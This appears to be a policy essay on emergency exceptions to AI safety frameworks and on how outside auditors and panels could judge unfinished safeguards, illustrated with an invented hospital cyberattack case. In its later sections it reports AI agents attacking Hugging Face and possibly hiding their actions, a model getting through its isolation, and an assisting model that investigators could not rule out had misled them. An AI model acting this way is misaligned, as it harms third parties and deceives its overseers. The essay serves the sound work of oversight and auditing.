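The sociologist Diane Vaughan found that people can drift into great danger without meaning to break any rules. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she studied the space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber rings sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets, and hot gas was not supposed to damage these seals. When engineers found damage after a flight in 1981, they analysed it and decided that the seals still had enough margin of safety. Worse damage followed on later flights, and they kept finding reasons to accept it. In 1985 NASA placed a formal constraint on launches because of the seals, then waived it for flight after flight, including Challenger's last.

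In what Vaughan called the normalisation of deviance, each decision made the next one look ordinary, and the people involved mostly believed they were following procedure. A developer could drift in the same way even if every use of the exception required a form, a meeting and a signature, because the committee would compare each request with the last one that had turned out well.

A record of exceptions without a disaster would be weak evidence that they are safe. If each exception carried a 2% chance of disaster, 40 times the figure assumed for the restricted release, ten in a row would still pass without a disaster about 82% of the time. By then the company might regard the finished classifier as a formality.

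### The terms of an exception

The terms below each block a particular kind of abuse, and each could also keep help from people who need it.

#### Who can open it

To stop a developer from calling a rival's launch an emergency, the exception should be triggered only by a fact that somebody outside the company establishes, such as a health ministry's declaration that attacks have closed emergency departments. Emergency authorisation of medicines already works this way. However, a list of triggers will omit some crises, and a government may be slow to declare one because it is embarrassed or because its own computers are down. Adding a general phrase such as "or a comparable threat to life" would cover more cases, but it would also make it easier for the developer's lawyers to argue that a lesser event qualifies.

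The developer should also need outside agreement, because the people who want the release shouldn't be the only ones to judge whether it qualifies. Suppose 2% of cases are real emergencies, and the company's own test and an outside panel each approve 90% of those and 10% of ordinary cases. If their mistakes are independent, requiring both approvals would let through 81% of real emergencies and 1% of ordinary cases, so about 62% of approved cases would be real emergencies. But their mistakes won't be independent if the panel relies on the developer's summary, so its members need the test results and a way to question the engineers.

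Getting outside agreement takes time, and an official may know little about AI or face political pressure to approve. A standing panel that already knows the developer's systems could probably answer within a day. If it doesn't answer, the developer should have to wait, because otherwise it could get approval by asking when the panel was unlikely to respond.

#### What has to stay in place

Without a minimum that nobody can waive, "provisional safeguard" could mean almost nothing. The minimum should include whatever the developer can't usefully add later: protection of the weights, identity checks, complete logs and a working way to shut the model off. The developer should set this minimum before a crisis, as the FDA set its vaccine standard before the results came in, because once the crisis begins people will be tempted to require only what they already have ready.

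A fixed minimum can fail in the same way as Anthropic's old requirements. If it is too high, the exception is useless, and if it names a particular tool, it may be out of date by the next model. A safer clause describes what the protection must achieve. For the hospitals, it could require that nobody can run a task of several hundred steps without a person reviewing it. The developer could meet this requirement with analysts on the first day and with the classifier later.

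Limiting access to a narrow group of users keeps an emergency deployment from turning into a product launch. The developer should choose users because they need the model for this crisis, and should not use the exception to win customers. This will leave some people out. A small clinic under attack may have no one who can pass the security checks, while a large hospital group that already buys from the developer gets access immediately. Giving access to a national response team that serves all of them would be fairer, though slower for each one.

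#### How it ends

The exception should expire automatically, so that anyone who wants to continue it has to justify doing so. The FDA's exception for unreviewed COVID-19 tests had no expiry date and outlasted the shortage. An expiry date can also do harm, if the hospitals lose the model on day 15 while the attackers are still in their networks. The panel could allow one renewal if the emergency continues and the engineers have made progress. Unlimited renewals would make the exception permanent, even if each renewal were reasonable.

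Someone must also have the power to stop the release before it expires. The developer's head of safety and the panel should each be able to do this without the chief executive's permission, because a warning may come when stopping would be embarrassing. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan bill in the US Congress, would require large developers to build and maintain technical means of shutting down their models in an emergency, Inc. Russia reports. But if attackers knew that a few signs of misuse would shut down the repair model, they could fake those signs and leave the hospitals without it. The developer should therefore be able to cut off a single hospital or kind of task as well as the whole service.

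#### Who finds out

Public notice prevents developers from using the exception secretly, and it provides some of the deterrent that Lohmann's theory calls for. A developer that must announce that it released a model without a required safeguard will think harder about whether it needs the exception. But criminals can also learn from the announcement that there is a gap and roughly how long they have to exploit it. To limit this risk, the developer could publish its use of the exception, the reasons and the end date within two days, and share the technical details and the list of users only with the panel and the authorities until the gap is closed.

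Finally, an outside reviewer should examine the decision afterwards. The reviewer should judge it by what the developer knew on the first day, because a bad decision can turn out well by luck. The reviewer should also look at all of the developer's earlier exceptions together. This could reveal the kind of drift that Vaughan found, which is hard to see one case at a time. A drawback of reviews is that staff who fear a lawsuit may write less down during the crisis. For the review to have consequences, the developer should lose the right to use the exception again until it has fixed the problems the reviewer found.

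### A sample clause

An exception with these terms could be fairly short:

> The developer may give named users a model before a required safeguard is complete only if a public authority has declared an emergency that threatens lives, no approved model or in-house work by the developer can meet the need, and an outside panel appointed before the emergency agrees in writing. If the panel does not answer, the developer must wait. The developer must protect the weights, verify every user, log all use, have people review long tasks, and have a tested way to shut the model off. It may admit only users who need the model for this emergency, and may charge them no more than its costs. Permission lasts 14 days, and the panel may renew it once for up to 14 more. The panel or the developer's head of safety may end it at any time. The developer must announce the exception within two days and publish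 an outside review within 90 days of the exception's end. It may not use this clause again until it has corrected the faults found in the review. Any change that loosens this framework takes effect 90 days after publication.

The last sentence may matter most, because a developer that could rewrite its rule in an afternoon would not need to satisfy a panel. With a 90-day delay on changes, the exception would be the only quick way to depart from the rule. The delay also applies to removing the sentence itself, so the developer could not get around it by deleting it first. A company determined to go ahead could still break the clause and risk a penalty in California.

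The hospitals would not get the model automatically, because the panel would first have to ask how much an early release would help beyond an older model and the developer's in-house repairs. If attackers had hit 300 hospitals and the developer could handle only 50 itself, the case for giving the other 250 the model would be strong, provided there were enough analysts to review their long tasks. A rival's launch would not meet the first condition.

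### Compared with having no exception

A framework with no exception is easier to understand and harder to argue with. It also gives engineers the clearest reason to finish safeguards early, just as not building levees discourages people from settling on a flood plain. If the test for an emergency would, in a real crisis, pass more than a few per cent of ordinary cases, then by the earlier arithmetic having no exception is also better, even though some hospitals would wait for help they could have had.

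The case for a ban depends on the developer being held to it. In a severe crisis, a developer that can amend its framework overnight will face great pressure to do so, possibly from the government as well as the hospitals. It would then release the model under a softer rule with no panel, no minimum protection and no end date. A written exception is better than that. The choice between an exception and a ban is close only where a law or regulator would actually enforce the ban.

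The sample clause would also be hard to put into practice. Somebody has to appoint and pay the panel, and its members need access to secret test results. If the developer chooses the members, they may side with it so that they are chosen again. Until an independent panel exists, the clause amounts to a ban, because nobody can give the required agreement.

### Compared with preparing beforehand

Preparation reduces the need for an exception. If rehearsals and advance work on the classifier cut the wait from 20 days to 5, and the disaster risk builds evenly, the restricted release would beat waiting by only about 20 units instead of 82. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) proposes emergency planning based on tests for dangerous capabilities, thresholds, and safety measures that developers prepare in advance. A developer could write down which measures to switch on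 at each threshold and practise doing so, instead of deciding during the attacks.

There is little public evidence that developers have done this. In August 2026 Guidelight AI Standards, an organisation that promotes safe practices for advanced AI, assessed how Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta and xAI would contain a model that tried to escape human control, and found few containment plans ready for an emergency. Guidelight defines a containment plan as a protocol written in advance that specifies which permissions the company will revoke, who may keep working with the model and on what terms, and when to shut the model down completely, according to Inc. Russia.

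Assodigitale's *Studio* (2026) explains that Guidelight scored companies on six practices from its own standard, using only public material. The practices included monitoring models inside the company, suspending work after a rise in suspicious behaviour, and getting outside checks. OpenAI scored highest, with 3 out of 5, because it had repeatedly paused work after incidents and described what it would do before restarting. However, it had no formal public plan for future incidents. Anthropic and Meta scored lowest.

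The scores measure only what companies have published, and a company may have a good unpublished plan. OpenAI said it has a process for restricting permissions, pausing work and taking a model offline, and that it has used this process. Google said the assessment did not cover all of its safety measures but did not answer whether it had an unpublished plan, and Meta declined to say. Anthropic's ranking is notable because the company had come first in the Future of Life Institute's broader index a month earlier, and a good general safety record does not show that a company has published an emergency plan.

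Guidelight was also asking about runaway models, not about hospitals that need help. A containment plan would give the developer the power to stop and some of the minimum protection, but it wouldn't vet hospitals in advance or finish a classifier. Still, Steven Adler, Guidelight's chief scientist and a former OpenAI safety researcher, said the company has to write the plan before the emergency, including the permissions, the limits and the thresholds for taking a model offline, and that applies to both cases. A developer that hasn't practised shutting a model down shouldn't release one early on the assumption that it can.

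Rehearsals can't prepare a company for everything, and a plan that nobody updates may be worse than none if people trust it. But rehearsals could provide evidence of how often the panel approves requests it should refuse, which real emergencies are too rare to provide. The developer could mix invented requests into the panel's drills, most of them ordinary product launches presented as crises. If the panel refused 50 of these false crises in a row, its true rate of false approvals would be very unlikely to be as high as 10%. It would take about 115 refusals in a row to show with 95% confidence that the rate was below 2.6%, the point at which the exception starts to do more harm than good. Even then, the drills would not have tested the panel under the pressure of a real request, such as a call from a hospital.

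## How can an auditor judge a safeguard that no earlier policy described?

Under the sample clause, a panel of outsiders has to agree to an emergency release, and an outside reviewer has to examine it afterwards. The safeguard they assess may be one the engineers devised that morning, such as a rota of analysts who read every long task, and the developer's framework may contain no standard for it. An auditor, meaning an outside or organisationally independent party that checks a developer's conduct or safety claims, can still reach useful conclusions, but these will be narrower than "this is safe" and will depend heavily on what the developer lets the auditor see.

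### Two questions and four findings

Whether a developer followed its policy is a different question from whether its system is safe enough. A developer whose policy covers only biological weapons could release the repair model to everyone, with no protection against hackers, and still comply with the policy. Suppose another developer's policy requires a finished classifier for long tasks. In the crisis, this developer instead gives the model to 20 hospitals and has an analyst approve each step before the model carries it out. That breaks the policy, but it might protect the public better than the classifier would.

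On the policy question, an auditor needs four possible findings.

| Finding | When does it apply? | Example from the hospital case |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance | A rule covers the case, and the developer followed it | The policy requires a low risk, and the developer showed that human review made the risk low |
| Approved departure | The developer set a rule aside under an exception in the policy, and the right people agreed beforehand | The panel allowed 14 days without the finished classifier |
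| Breach | The developer broke a rule without such permission | The chief executive released the model without asking the panel |
| Gap in the policy | No rule decides the case | The policy covers only biological weapons |

A policy's ordinary release rules still apply in an emergency, so a policy that doesn't mention emergencies doesn't necessarily have a gap. If there is a gap, the auditor should publish it and then judge separately whether the safeguard is adequate. A gap shouldn't count as a pass, because developers would then do better in audits by putting less in their policies.

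A new safeguard can comply with a policy that requires a result, such as stopping slow attacks, and the auditor then has to judge the evidence that it achieves that result. If the policy requires a particular tool, such as a classifier, an improvised substitute is either a breach or an approved departure, however well it works.

Some outside assessments address only one of the questions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. That is a safety question, and a company could do badly on it without breaking any promise.

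Checking a policy also takes more than reading it. Anthropic's classifiers against biological weapons did not run on its human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. An auditor who had read the policy and tested the public product would have found the classifiers working. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of mistake an abstraction error, in which an auditor is right about the part examined but wrong about the company.

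### Evidence that can exist within days

The easiest evidence to produce is a record of the decision, written while people are making it. It should state what the team knew, what it didn't know, who objected and why the team rejected the objection. A record written three weeks later will tend to leave out the doubts that turned out not to matter. The developer can send the auditor a copy within the hour, so that nobody can later change the record to make the decision look better.

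The record should also contain conditions for stopping. The developer might promise to suspend access if the analysts fall more than an hour behind, or if a repair task contacts a machine outside the hospital's network. Such conditions are especially useful for an unfamiliar safeguard, because an auditor who doesn't know how the classifier works can still check whether the developer followed them.

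The engineers can run the rough classifier in observation mode, in which it marks suspicious tasks but doesn't block them. The auditor then compares its marks with the analysts' decisions. If the analysts find ten suspicious tasks and the classifier marked nine of them, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 56% to nearly 100%. The comparison also can't reveal attacks that both the classifier and the analysts missed.

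Replaying past incidents is quick too, but the auditor should choose the incidents and keep some hidden so that engineers can't tune the filter to them.

Outside attackers can test the safeguard from the first day, and the auditor should let each of them try repeatedly. Bengio and colleagues reported in November 2025 that attackers with ten tries at bypassing a model's safeguards succeeded about half the time. Even a good result may not carry over to real use. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very hard to ensure that test results mean much outside the settings tested (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026).

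### How much an auditor can conclude

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit justifies.

| Level | How long does it take? | What does the auditor see? | What could the auditor conclude? | What could the auditor miss? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | The system with its filters on and off, and some internal information | A three-week test found no sign that the system reliably helps with new cyberattacks | Gaps between documents and practice, and any concealment |
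| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Internal documents, safety cases, samples of logs, and staff in several departments | The developer's test results can be reproduced, and it followed its release procedure | Problems in areas not sampled, and sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Years | All models, systems and decisions, with continuous monitoring | The developer has no hidden training runs above an agreed size | Extremely sophisticated deception |
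| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks and surprise inspections | The developer kept to agreed limits even if it tried to cheat | Completely new methods of evasion |

In January 2026, they thought only AAL-1 was achievable immediately and expected AAL-2 to be ready by the middle of the year. They thought AAL-3 might be feasible in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, if large investments began soon. Their very rough cost estimates were $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for AAL-3 and AAL-4. Several of the co-authors work for organisations that assess AI companies, so they have an interest in more auditing, though they are open about what the cheaper levels can miss.

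The hospitals' 20-day wait is shorter than many AAL-1 audits. An auditor hired on the first day might finish after the engineers do, so the developer needs one who already knows its systems. Auditors would routinely review safety exceptions as they happen only at AAL-3, which isn't available yet.

Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to lapse when the conditions behind them change. If engineers update the classifier every night, a finding about Monday's version may no longer hold on Tuesday. The auditor can partly address this by certifying things that change less often, such as the list of users and the power to shut the model off.

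### Can a safety case cover an unfinished safeguard?

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed using safety cases in decisions to develop a model as well as decisions to deploy it. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) trace the method to safety-critical industries and tie each case to a specific context, so a safety case for use in 20 named hospitals does not cover use by the public.

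In September 2026 OpenAI proposed requiring a safety case before frontier training could continue, which puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue. If OpenAI had written such a case before it restarted training in August, it would have had to explain why its isolation would hold. When a model got through the isolation in September, an auditor could have used that argument to find which piece of evidence was wrong. But the requirement protects people only if someone outside the team that wants to continue judges the argument.

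A developer can write a safety case while a safeguard is unfinished, as long as the argument doesn't rely on the unfinished part. For the hospitals, it could argue that it has verified every user, that analysts review each long task, and that it can end access within minutes. It would leave the rough classifier out of the argument, because a forecast that the classifier will be ready on day 20 doesn't reduce the risk on day 3.

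The developer could then revise the case as evidence came in, perhaps allowing more tasks once the classifier had proved useful. Somebody would have to check each revision, which would take people away from other work. Some releases couldn't be justified this way. In a general release, for example, analysts couldn't read every user's long tasks, so the safety case would need the finished classifier.

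### What outside reviewers have been allowed to see

#### The Hugging Face investigation

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what the agents did and why. The researchers had agreed with OpenAI on seven questions, including which models took part, how they worked together and whether they hid their actions. The scope excluded how well the safeguards worked and whether OpenAI's planned repairs were adequate. The investigation therefore answered neither of the two audit questions, but it supplied facts needed to answer them. OpenAI also hired outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate its main findings, according to its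 *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

On the first two visits, the investigators worked with about 285 records of agents' activity, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. They pointed out gaps, and on the third visit OpenAI supplied a much fuller set, bringing the total to about 1,300. To check for remaining gaps, the investigators chose 100 of the agents' messages at random and looked for the record of the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that their set covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant messages. An auditor in a hurry could use the same check to look for gaps in the evidence, since the developer will usually choose what the auditor sees first.

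The investigators could not run the main model involved. METR has argued that investigators should be able to, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The three of them also had far too much text to read, so they gave most of it to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. They caught several errors in its work and could not rule out that it had misled them.

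METR took no payment but used free computing credits that it valued at roughly $400,000. OpenAI could redact anything non-public, but the investigators could state whether it had removed anything important. They admitted that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in had affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stood by their conclusions. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the US agency that investigates air crashes.

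#### A safeguard that was still changing

METR and Redwood's pilot review of OpenAI's monitoring, which ran from 21 July to 11 August, came closer to auditing an unfinished safeguard. OpenAI was expanding the monitoring during the review, so the reviewers judged it as it had stood on 21 July, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Fixing a date was sensible because reviewers can't test a system that keeps changing. But the version they reviewed no longer existed by the time the public read about its flaws in October.

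OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. The reviewers could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted from it, so readers could not tell whether anything important was missing.

#### Reviews of Anthropic's Risk Reports

METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February Risk Report about automated research. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but thought Anthropic's evidence was inadequate to show this. A staff survey was too small and its questions too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR's own conclusion relied partly on evidence that appeared after the model's release. An emergency audit could easily end the same way, with the auditor believing that a release was safe but that the developer lacked good grounds for thinking so at the time.

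METR was more satisfied with a different Anthropic document, which covered the risk that Opus 4.6 might sabotage its operators. METR read an unredacted version and, in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), found the evidence generally clear. Neither review's published summary comments on safeguards that Anthropic introduced partway through a rollout, so neither sets a precedent for the hospital case.

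Outside review of Anthropic is also patchy. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) noted that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust had not requested an external review of the August Risk Report. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* criticized Anthropic for disclosing no independent assessment of that model's chemical and biological risks, even though the company's own assessment was largely subjective.

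#### Embedded evaluators

Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a company for weeks or months. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised them "employee-like access", and on 16 November the company signed agreements with four organisations. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months studying whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce has six weeks to examine the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will study the models' inner workings, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

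thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of organisations but pointed out that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. If OpenAI released a model under an emergency exception, these agreements would give nobody the job of deciding whether it had broken its rules.

Critics say evaluators have much less access to OpenAI than Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of a safety research group, told Boise State Public Radio that none of the evaluators can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the groups seem free to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). In many cases, OpenAI also approves each member of the outside team, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). OpenAI replied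 that no standards for this work exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators, and that they can ask to speak to other staff.

The critics seem right that this falls short of the promise. An evaluator can study a training run without reading Slack, but internal messages may be the best record of what staff believed on the day of a release. Apollo's terms are better than the summer pilot's in one respect, since OpenAI can't redact a finding simply because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions.

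Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay it directly. The two companies already run a business group together, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks who said that, as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were also seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions, but that it reserved the right to approve reports from new firms. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information, not to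 approve whole reports.

### Auditing the hospital release

In this invented example, the developer adopted the sample clause a year ago and already has an auditor working inside the company. A health ministry has declared an emergency, and the panel has agreed to the release. The developer has 30 analysts who can each review four long tasks a day, so the hospitals can run 120 such tasks a day.

#### Day 0

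The auditor can confirm that the panel agreed in writing before anyone got access, that the developer has verified every user, and that a trial shutdown took four minutes. The auditor should also run an older model on some of the hospitals' software, because the clause applies only if no approved model can do the job. If every check passes, the auditor can sign a finding of approved departure. The auditor should state in the finding that it holds for at most 120 long tasks a day and only while the arrangements stay the same.

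The auditor can't certify that the safeguards work. Nobody knows yet whether the analysts would recognise a slow attack, and the classifier has no track record in real use.

If the framework had no exception and required the finished classifier, the same release would be a breach. If the framework required only that the risk be low, the auditor would have to report that the developer had not yet shown compliance.

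#### Day 7

The hospitals have run 800 long tasks. Outside testers ran 40 disguised attacks on copies of hospital systems and mixed them into the analysts' queue. The analysts caught 36, and the classifier, in observation mode, flagged 30. Two attacks, or 5%, got past both. The developer had promised to stop if more than 10% got through, so it may continue. But with only 40 attacks, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 17%. The auditor can certify the measured result and ask for more test attacks, but can't certify that the true rate is below 10%.

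The auditor also picks 100 of the 800 tasks from the hospitals' own records and looks for the analysts' review of each. One has no review, and by following it up the auditor finds that it was one of 15 tasks that ran unreviewed on the fourth night, when the analysts had fallen behind and somebody let the waiting tasks run. (A sample of this size had about an 87% chance of including at least one of the 15.) The auditor records a breach for those 15 tasks, even if all of them were harmless repairs. The rest of the release is still an approved departure.

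#### Day 20

The classifier is finished, and the final tests went well. On day 19, however, an engineer loosened one setting because hospitals had complained about false alarms, so the tests were run on a version that is no longer in use. The auditor should ask the developer to keep the analysts in place and repeat the tests, which takes two days. The panel renewed the permission on day 14, so there is time.

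On day 22 the auditor can certify that the developer now complies with its ordinary rule. This does not change the findings for the first three weeks. The auditor also can't certify that nobody misused the model, because a stolen exploit might not turn up for months. The result wouldn't support a general release either, since 40 test attacks and use by some hospital staff are weak evidence of how the safeguard would perform with the public.

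### Does the standard have to come first?

Auditors have good reasons to insist on a standard written in advance. Without one, the developer can look at the test results before deciding what counts as good enough. For example, it might set the limit at 10% if 5% of test attacks get through, but at 15% if 12% do. The auditor also has a weaker basis for objecting when an executive says that hospitals are waiting for the system.

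The developer can object that no policy written last year could have described this attack or this safeguard, and that patients go without help each day people spend agreeing on a standard. This objection is much weaker if the standard sets a required result, such as the maximum share of test attacks that can get through.

The standard can also be written during the crisis, as long as it is set before the results are known, as the FDA's vaccine standard was. In the hospital case, the developer and the auditor could agree on the 10% limit in an hour on the first morning and send it to the panel. This limit would be worse than one agreed a year earlier, because people already want the release, but far better than one agreed on day 7. If the developer won't commit to any limit before the tests, the auditor should refuse to sign anything about safety.

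### Can the same auditor approve and review?

An auditor who approves a safeguard on day 0 has a reason to find later that it was adequate. Accountants call this a self-review threat. It can affect honest auditors too, because people tend to remember their own reasons as better than they were.

Something similar happened with OpenAI's gpt-oss models, whose weights the company released in 2025. METR (2025) made 17 recommendations about how OpenAI should test the models for dangerous abilities, and OpenAI reported adopting 9. METR then reviewed the published work and judged that OpenAI had at least partly addressed all six of the most urgent recommendations. METR disclosed its role, and its judgment may well be correct. But it was partly judging whether OpenAI had taken its advice, so it was less likely to notice a problem that the advice had missed.

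Using a different auditor afterwards takes longer, because the new auditor has to learn the developer's systems. There may also be too few qualified organisations. One organisation, METR, has worked on the Hugging Face investigation, the review of OpenAI's monitoring and the reviews of Anthropic's reports.

It is better for the auditor to confirm facts during the crisis and leave the approval to the panel. The auditor can later review a factual finding, such as "the shutdown took four minutes", more impartially than its own judgement that "this release is acceptable". But the auditor will have chosen which facts to check on day 0, and might be slow to admit that another fact mattered more. Another organisation should therefore lead the final review, with access to the auditor's notes and the right to question the auditor. If none is available, members of the auditor's staff who had no part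 in the day 0 checks should lead the review, and their report should disclose that they work for the same auditor.
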